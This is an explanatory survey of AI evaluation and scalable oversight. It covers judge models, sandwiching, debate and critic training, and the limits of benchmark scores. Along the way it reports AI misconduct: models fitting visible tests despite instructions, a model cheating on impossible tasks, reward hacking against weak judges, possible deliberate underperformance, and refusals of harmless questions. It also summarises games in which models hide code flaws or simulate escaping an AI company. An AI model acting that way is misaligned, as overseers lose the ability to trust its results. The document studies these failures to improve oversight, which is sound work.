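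When models can see the tests, they may write code to fit them. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five fairly small models 148 hard programming tasks. In some runs the models saw only a description of the task. In others they also saw all the tests that would decide their score, sometimes with an instruction not to use them. The table gives the range across models.

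| What the model saw | Passed on one attempt | Passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 15.5–24.4% | 29.1–37.2% |
| Description and all the tests | 37.2–54.7% | 57.4–72.3% |

The one-attempt range in the bottom row includes the runs with the ban, so every model that was told to ignore the tests still outscored the best model that hadn't seen them. Some models scored higher with the ban than without it. Showing models only about half of the tests reduced the advantage but didn't remove it.

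These figures don't measure how often the models cheated, because a test can also clarify a vague request and may help a model write a better program. The researchers scored the programs on the same tests the models had seen, so the scores can't distinguish better programs from ones that merely fit those tests. The results are stronger evidence that the models didn't follow the instruction, although a person who had read the tests might also find them hard to ignore.

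Instructions don't reliably stop stronger models from cheating either, as Claude Mythos Preview showed when it cheated on impossible tasks. That result is easier to interpret because a model can't pass an impossible task by writing a better program.

Hidden tests are a better safeguard than instructions. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are correct, and 30 of the 60 faulty ones pass the visible tests. Of the 70 programs that pass, 43% are faulty. If hidden tests catch 24 of those 30, 6 of the remaining 46 programs are faulty, or 13%. But if the developer then trains the model on the hidden tests' results, the training will reward whatever those 6 programs did, much as RLHF can reward outputs that a reward model wrongly scores highly.

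A proof can show that a program is correct for every possible input. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean. The new version passed its tests, and the system then proved the code correct for every input.

"Correct" here means that the program meets a written specification, and people can write a poor one. For example, a specification for a compression program might require only that unpacking a file restores the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet this specification but save no space.

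### Which goals can become checks

A goal works well as a check if people can state in advance what counts as success, a program can test for it, and anything that passes the test is acceptable. The Hadamard matrix meets all three conditions, and so does a theorem with a short, familiar statement if people only want it proved.

Many requests only partly meet the conditions. A company that wants better software can measure its speed and test its output, but it has no exact test for whether the next programmer will find the code easy to understand. Health advice and the other tasks that Cotra called fuzzy are even harder to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts open-ended questions and complex work by agents in the same category, since several different outcomes may be good. Developers can train a model to score such work, but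 the score is again a proxy.

If a model claims to have read every file, a program can check that claim against a log, but no program can check in general whether the model did its best.

Limits on how a model may reach its goal are especially easy to leave out of a check. In the security exercises where Claude models broke into real companies, the goal was to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and success is simple to check. A check on the data alone would give the same mark to a model that solved the exercise and one that attacked an outside company to get the answer. The testers could add a rule against contacting outside systems and use the network log to enforce it. They would still have to think of everything else a skilled but careless attacker might do, including methods that no human attacker has tried.

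## Weaker judges grading stronger models

Many tasks, such as writing a research plan, summarizing a long report or advising on a complicated illness, have no answer key, no result to wait for and no program that can check the work. Someone has to read the response and decide whether it is good. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead. A new model may be better at the task than the model judging it.

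Suppose a judge's verdict is right 90% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, the share of its answers that the judge approves is

0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*.

A model that is right 95% of the time scores 86.0%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 89.2%. The better model makes a fifth as many mistakes but scores only 3.2 points higher.

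Anyone who knows the judge's accuracy can reverse the formula to recover the models' true accuracy, but a small error in the judge's assumed accuracy can noticeably change the result. If the judge is right 88% of the time instead of 90%, the same models score 84.2% and 87.2%, which is 1.8 and 2.0 points lower. Each drop is more than half the gap between the models' scores. A tester who assumed 88% when the true figure was 90% would convert the score of 89.2% into an accuracy of 101.6%.

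The judge may also grade one model more accurately than another. If its verdicts are right 92% of the time for the weaker model, whose mistakes are easy to spot, and 88% of the time for the stronger one, the weaker model scores higher, at 87.8% to 87.2%.

### How much expert work a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that high agreement with experts, which testers often cite to defend a judge model, does not guarantee that the judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with experts on a share *r* of the answers can score a model too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*. Two models must therefore differ by more than 2(1 − *r*) before the judge is certain to rank them correctly. At 85% agreement that is 30 percentage points, and leading models usually differ by only a few.

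The usual remedy is to have experts mark a small random sample of the answers. The tester finds the average difference between the experts' marks and the judge's, and uses it to correct the judge's score on a much larger set. If the judge approves 86% of the large set, and the experts' approval rate on the sample is 9 percentage points higher than the judge's, the corrected score is 95%. The corrected score is right on average, but imprecise if the sample is small. The judge is useful only if it reduces the number of expert marks needed for a given precision.

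The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the experts' marks and the judge's. To match the precision of *n* expert marks, a tester with unlimited judge marks still needs at least *n*(1 − ρ²) expert marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other method that is right on average can do better, if experts mark a random sample and every answer is marked either right or wrong. They also prove that ρ² is at most ½ when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. In that case, the tester needs at least half as many expert marks as without the judge, however many answers the judge marks.

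For the judge that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives these figures:

| Model's true accuracy | Expert marks needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 80% | 468 |
| 90% | 610 |
| 95% | 748 |
| 99% | 934 |

The judge saves more than half the work on the weakest model and almost nothing on the strongest, because a very good model makes few mistakes and the judge's own mistakes obscure them. Suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 answers wrong and the judge's verdict is also wrong on 5. At best, the judge rejects all 5 wrong answers along with 5 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, but testers can learn that only by having experts mark some answers. Even in this favourable case, they need 526 expert marks instead of 1,000.

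In experiments with yes-or-no marks, the possible saving in expert marks stayed below half except when leading models judged a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The theorem doesn't rule out larger savings on tasks where judging is much easier than doing the work. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the minimum share of expert marks still needed falls from a half to a quarter.

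### Modelling the judge's mistakes

Testers can also accept a method that is slightly wrong on average if its estimates vary less. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose one. It estimates three rates together: how often the model fails, how often the judge catches a failure, and how often the judge raises a false alarm. These are related by

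share of answers flagged = catch rate × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate).

The method chooses the three rates that best fit both a small set of expert marks and a large set of judge marks. It also uses the expert marks to limit the range of accuracy the judge can have. Suppose experts have marked 100 answers and found five failures, and the judge caught four of them. The method then requires the catch rate to be between about 52% and 89%. This range narrows as experts mark more answers.

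These limits reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when expert marks were scarce.

The method assumes that the expert marks are correct, that both sets are random samples of the same model's answers, and that the judge's error rates are the same throughout each group. The first assumption is the hardest to defend when the model is better than the experts. If the experts wrongly reject 4% of its answers, the method counts those answers as failures, and adding more judge marks makes the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

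### Judges that share a model's mistakes

A judge model working from its own knowledge may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The researchers measured each model's accuracy by also asking the questions in multiple-choice form.

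To measure resemblance, they had to allow for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A simple measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

so if these two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The researchers' own version also takes account of which wrong answers the models favour and how probable each model considers them.

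Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real ability, because good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the small model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

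Suppose the judge in the opening example approves every mistake by the model that is right 95% of the time, because the judge would have made the same mistakes. That model's score rises from 86.0% to 90.5%, which puts it ahead of the model that is right 99% of the time.

Choosing a judge from another company helps only if its mistakes are different. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. People's mistakes are still less like a model's than another model's are. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports an error similarity of 0.60 between a Claude model and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between people and a model, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Adding human judgement can therefore help even when people are no more accurate than the judge model.

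### Sandwiching

Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors "scalable oversight". Cotra, who described GPT-3 as narrowly superhuman, proposed a way to test solutions to it that is now known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. For medical advice, a test might run as follows:

1. Researchers choose a model that knows more medicine than ordinary people but whose answers doctors can still assess.
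2. People with no medical training try to get good advice from the model, or train it to give good advice. They may use AI tools but may not ask a doctor.
3. Doctors then grade the advice.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by comparing what non-experts achieve with what experts would have achieved. Suppose a model gives good medical advice 60% of the time at first, 75% after non-experts train it, and 85% if doctors train it instead. The non-experts have achieved 15 of the 25 percentage points of improvement that doctors would have achieved.

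In 2022 Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. People who answered difficult questions while talking to a language model did better than either people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. Some people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

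That strategy can work without anyone evaluating the model's answers. Suppose a person answers the 30 questions out of 100 that they know, and leaves the other 70 to a model that gets 70% of any set right. Together they get 30 + 49 = 79 right. But the person adds nothing once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

### Help that makes people agree

To prevent this, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer from memory, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told 192 people that GPT-3.5 was usually but not always right, and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly.

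Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the model alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference too small to rule out chance. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

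In 72 conversations, the person ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from what it said. In 20 others, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In a second experiment, people who researched the answers online became more confident in the model's answers even when those were wrong.

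Shi and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people, working without help and deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. The groups and Claude Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

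The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Claude produced up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, and the person handled the parts where Gemini had low confidence.

| | People's accuracy overall | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 36.7% (Claude), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Possible answers from Claude | 61.7% | 20.6% |
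| Question split up by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Claude's suggestions, the share of all questions that people got right and the model got wrong fell from about 12.7% to 7.1%. On one set of questions, people saw Claude's list of answers but not which one it favoured. When the favoured answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

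The study was not a controlled comparison, so the researchers did not treat this as proof that the help caused the change. They also tried 260 ways of using stated or measured confidence to decide whether to trust the people or the model. On average, even the best rule for each one did slightly worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate.

### Experts checking an AI judge

Experts might be harder to mislead. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. The experts rated each video alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points without telling the experts, who knew only that the AI could be wrong.

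They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The researchers kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video alone, so errors that require outside knowledge would probably be harder to catch.

Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 scores and 100 of them are wrong. At these rates, the experts would object to 44 of the wrong scores and accept the other 56. They would also object to 90 right scores. The error rate would fall from 10% among all the scores to about 6.5% among those the experts accepted, but two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

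The AI's help still seems to have been worthwhile. On the scores that nobody had altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments. The study had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so some of this improvement may have come from rating them a second time. The AI also flagged an error that all 12 experts had missed, in a video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division.

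Scientists have reported similar strengths and weaknesses in AI reviews of research papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed reviewers and area chairs at the AAAI-26 conference and found that 47% thought the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch. But 49% thought it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

### Adding a critic

People who get help from the model they are judging, or from one like it, tend to accept its mistakes. A second model can instead look for faults in the answer. Earlier research found that such critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes include problems that don't exist.

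In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps weaker models judge a stronger one. One copy of the strong model solved a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and argued for its solution. Another copy then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. They compared judges that heard both copies with judges that heard only the first. They scored the judges on recognising both right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

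| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Whether a pair benefited depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checked the critic's claims, not on the gap in problem-solving ability. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a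 rule, but the explanation is plausible. Letting the two sides reply to each other added almost nothing to a single critique, which takes less compute.

### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a question about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

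Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. This comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model in ordinary use would choose its own answer.

The improvement also started from a low base, and guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged the debates, so the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about ten points. The experiment is fairly good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but not that it makes people reliable judges. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve the results.

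Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the judge models were right about 85–93% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did.

### Training against a critic

Developers also want judges for training, where a model has many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They used the problems' known answers only to measure progress.

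With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, much as happens when training exploits a reward model. The researchers also trained the same model to act as a critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and 74.7% with the critic. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

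Staying at the peak longer matters more than the two extra points, because developers with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic could learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem, even when the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a limit that short can also prevent a critic from explaining a real fault.

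These oversight methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### As the gap in ability widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had many pairs of models play four games in which one model tried to get past the other's oversight: a debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a flaw in a program, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They compared each model's success with its general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena Elo rating.

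The effect of ability depended on the game. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot.

The researchers also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is

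*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time have a 51% chance of all succeeding. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail.

At a gap of 400 Elo points, voters would be expected to prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time. For that gap, the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the programming game and 9.4% for the simulated escape. A judge who guessed in debate would succeed half the time, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew.

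These games are a poor basis for estimating the actual chance of controlling an AI system, because the models were playing roles and the long-range figures come from extending fitted lines. The more useful finding is that a method's success at one gap in ability is weak evidence that it will succeed at a larger one. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier debate research that found a similar problem with single advisers. As the adviser got stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate.

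### Tasks that no expert can grade

Sandwiching requires experts who can tell whether the non-experts succeeded. If a model is better than every doctor, no doctor can serve as the expert. Researchers can then only test a method on tasks that experts understand and hope it also works on harder ones.

One reply is to replace the experts with a mechanical check. Kenton and Elasky and their colleagues did this by choosing mathematics, programming and puzzles, and hiding the correct answers from the judge. Researchers can then use models that are much better than people at those tasks. But the judge still has to follow an argument about a problem with a definite answer, and Elasky and colleagues consider it untested whether their results carry over to other tasks. They advise checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge, although this also requires knowing the right answers.

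Experts who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out some answers. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient might still be sure the cause isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this partial knowledge to estimate a model's performance on tasks beyond any single expert.

In a simple version, each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. A model that is wrong 9% of the time will give the ruled-out answer on about 3% of questions, so testers can estimate its error rate by multiplying that share by three. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if testers knew all the answers. The estimate fails if specialists mostly rule out answers that the model wouldn't give. The method also can't help with questions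 that every specialist gets wrong.

Researchers can also vary the gap in ability between judge and model to see whether a method keeps working, as Engels and colleagues did. If non-experts supervised increasingly capable models equally well, that would be better evidence than a single success. But the trend could break if a more capable model found a new way to mislead its judge. For example, Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors. Experiments with weaker debaters would not reveal this if only stronger ones could do it.

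## What passing a test does and does not show

Even perfect grading would leave it unclear how able a system is. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has well-defined problems and careful marking, but its 2026 results can't show whether the best AI systems are better than the best contestants, because both got perfect scores.

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks, as did two AI systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. A year earlier, the contest could still separate the best contestants from AI systems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points in 2025, while five contestants scored 42.

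A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Manheim argues that when people and AI both score perfectly, we can't tell human performance from performance far beyond it. To see how little we can learn from a perfect score, suppose a solver has the same independent chance of solving each of the six IMO problems.

| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of a perfect score |
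|---|---|
| 61% | 5% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% |

A perfect score is good evidence that a solver's chance of solving each problem was above about 61%. It hardly distinguishes a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance, although a solver at 99% fails ten times as often. A perfect score on 60 such problems would raise the lower bound to about 95%, but it still wouldn't show whether the solver could solve harder ones.

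The tie also doesn't measure effort. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. It also reports that an investor gave the problems to four other leading models, which all scored 42 outside the official marking. If so, at least six systems have the same top score, and the contest can't rank them.

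A test can be saturated at scores below 100%. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 60 wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 940, and someone who didn't know about the wrong keys might think the model could still improve.

Harder tests postpone the problem. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six of the ten previously unseen mathematical problems in First Proof. That left room to measure progress, though models have advanced a good deal since. Collections of unsolved problems leave more room, because nobody has set a maximum score by solving them all.

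### At least this able

A perfect IMO score shows that a system can solve problems that hard, but it doesn't show that the system can't solve harder ones. A low score on a harder test wouldn't show that either, because someone may later find a prompt that gets better answers. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives another reason, which concerns the grader.

Let *P*(*s*) stand for everything the grader perceives about an item *s*. Two items *s* and *t* look alike to the grader if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*). The grader works out a verdict from what it perceives, so the verdict is *g*(*P*(*s*)) for some rule *g*. It follows that

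if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*), then *g*(*P*(*s*)) = *g*(*P*(*t*)).

In words, a grader has to give the same verdict on two items that it can't tell apart.

Mahran's example is a judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 kinds of solution. The judge can distinguish only ten kinds, because a valid solution ending in 7 looks the same as a flawed one ending in 7.

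The judge shows each solution to a system and asks for a solution in return that looks the same to the judge. Consider three systems:

- The careful reader takes in both the reasoning and the final answer. It always replies with valid reasoning and the same final answer.
- The skimmer takes in only the final answer, and also replies with valid reasoning and that answer.
- The misreader takes in only the final answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3.

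The judge catches the misreader, which sends the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so at least one reply has the wrong final answer. But the careful reader and the skimmer give identical replies to all 20 solutions, and both pass. Passing shows that both systems can tell the ten final answers apart, as the judge can, but not whether either can detect anything the judge can't.

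Adding a second judge who read the reasoning would help, because the two judges together could tell all 20 solutions apart. If the careful reader then matched the reasoning in its replies, it would pass a test that the skimmer must fail. Adding more solutions of the same kind wouldn't help, nor would adding a second judge who also read only final answers.

The same limit appeared in the earlier example of a model diagnosing 1,000 patients, where the improvement from a better prompt earned no credit under the doctors' answer key. The doctors have no warning that they need a better way of grading, because a pass from an inadequate grader looks the same as a pass from a good one.

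Mahran also concludes that anyone who infers from a model's answers alone that it lacks an ability must assume that it cooperated, because a model may underperform on purpose.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that a system's reply depends only on what it perceives of the current item, so the system carries no memory from one item to the next. The theory treats any random choice as part of the item. If the grader can't hold that choice fixed, a system that confuses two items may still pass on both by luck. Mahran proves that the chance is at most 1 in 4, and at most 1 in 1,024 if the grader presents each item five times.

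It also assumes that a model either always tells two items apart or never does. A real model may confuse them only some of the time, and Mahran leaves open how well the results extend to such cases.

A grader is guaranteed to catch a confused system only if the grader tries both of the items that the system confuses. A grader who doesn't know which items those are would have to try every item to be sure. This is easy with 20 solutions but impossible with all the questions someone might ask a language model, so passing a real test is weaker evidence than passing the test described in the theory.

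Telling things apart is necessary for ability but doesn't guarantee it. A program that copied every solution back to the judge would pass the test in the example without understanding any mathematics. The theory also shows only that a more perceptive system *could* give the same replies as a less perceptive one, not that it would choose to or could work out how.

These assumptions matter most for the claim that a pass guarantees a minimum. The claim that a verdict can't depend on a difference the grader doesn't detect relies on hardly any of them and is nearly true by definition. But the grader can be a program. A proof checker can detect a mistake that no mathematician has noticed, so it can support claims that human graders could not.

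### Right answers that ignore the data

Many tests of "AI scientists", which are agents that analyse data and report findings, give an agent a question and some data, then check only its conclusion against a key. The agent may have remembered the answer, so a correct conclusion does not necessarily show that it can analyse the data.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, propose changing the data to find out. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, and prepared altered versions of the data for each:

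- In the control version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels, which shouldn't affect the answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- In the reversed version, they edited the data to support a different answer.

A calculation fixed in advance settled each question, such as which type of cell had the highest average activity of a gene. The same calculation was run on every version of the data to confirm that the edit had worked. An agent got credit only if it answered correctly on the original data, changed its answer or said the data were insufficient when the evidence was missing, and switched to the new answer when the evidence supported it.

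Agents running on three Claude models were right 95% of the time by the ordinary measure, and 83% of the time without any data. By the stricter measure, they scored 41%.

In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, calling it "the only option left", and the benchmark marked this correct.

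That answer was reasonable for an agent forced to choose, and agents can often rule out the other options. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was withdrawn, and their accuracy on intact data didn't change. The low score therefore came partly from the format of the questions.

Ignoring reversed evidence is harder to excuse, because the data then supported one of the other options. The agents followed the data in only 61% of runs. A scientist could be right to distrust data that contradicted well-known biology, but ought to report the conflict. In most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned one.

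The agents could usually read the altered data. For ten of the questions, the researchers replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code so that the agents couldn't use what they already knew about it. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. When the evidence was reversed, the agents followed it in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They were therefore better at analysing data than the score of 58% suggested, although the score of 95% was weaker evidence of that ability than it appeared.

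This gap resembles the one OpenAI found in Codex, but is a weaker case of misalignment, because the user of a biology tool may want to learn either what is true of the cells or what this dataset supports, and nothing available to the agents showed that someone had edited the data.

Judge models had the original answer key and a summary of the agent's work, and they nearly always scored a run that ignored the reversed data above one that followed it. Instructing them to grade whether the answer followed the data mostly corrected this.

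The test had only 18 questions, so the exact percentages could easily differ on other tests. The researchers started with 193 questions, but a calculation on the supplied data could settle only 22 of them, and in four of those the original data didn't support the official answer.

The method is still promising for systems that know more than their graders, because graders need to know only how the answer should change when the data change, not the truth about the cells. That is easier to work out for a question about average gene activity than for a long analysis in which experts disagree about what the evidence supports.

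### One success and sixteen

A system can also use the right method and succeed only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured this on easy tasks with 544 short prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. Prompts in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

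Each prompt was run six times, and the results were used to calculate how often a model would succeed under different standards. The most lenient standard counts a family of four prompts as solved if the model gets any of them right in four tries at each. The strictest requires the model to be right on all 16 tries.

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
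| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when every try had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points under the strictest standard. It lost 4.4 of those 29.4 points by refusing to answer some harmless questions.

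A single failure sharply lowers the score under the strict standard. Suppose a model gets a prompt right in five of its six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them exclude the failed run, so the prompt scores 5/15, or 33%. If the model always gets the family's other three prompts right, the whole family also scores 33% under the strict standard, but 100% under the lenient one.

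A model can lose points on the strict score by being erratic or by failing a particular prompt every time. Across the 18 models in the comparison, each fault explained about half of the lost points. GPT-6.2 Astra was hardly erratic. It got 97.9% of prompts right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right in all four, so most of its lost points came from a few prompts that it almost never solved. GPT-6.2 Sol got 98.4% right at least once and 95.8% right in all four. Sol therefore scored higher on what a model can do at its best and Astra on what it does every time, though differences this small could be due to chance.

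These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, which makes the test harder than a random sample of simple questions. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the results are also less informative about text-only work.

They also don't show that people are more reliable. Four people answered the original prompt in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, lower than every single-try score in the table. The researchers had already dropped prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before that, people's accuracy was 80.3%. The researchers didn't ask people to answer the other versions or to repeat a prompt. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each of four related prompts correctly would get all four right only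 68% of the time.

The test is good evidence for the narrower claim that a model may nearly always succeed on one try and still be unsuitable for work in which every attempt matters. A mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that a computer accepts, but someone who lets an agent send payments can't discard its failures in the same way.

### Good conduct in a test

A single run can prove that a model has an ability or that it can misbehave. But a developer who wants to release a model needs alignment tests to show that it will misbehave rarely, if at all, and good runs can show this only for situations like the ones in the test.

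Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs. If its true rate of misconduct in such situations were 0.3%, it would get this result about 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a rate just below 0.3% would still produce nearly 30,000 cases of misconduct over ten million similar tasks.

This assumes the grader detects all misconduct. If it catches only 80%, the limit rises to about 0.37%. If it can't recognise a particular kind of misconduct at all, the 1,000 clean runs set no limit on that kind. Mahran's argument applies here too, because someone who can't tell an honest report from a false one will give both the same mark.

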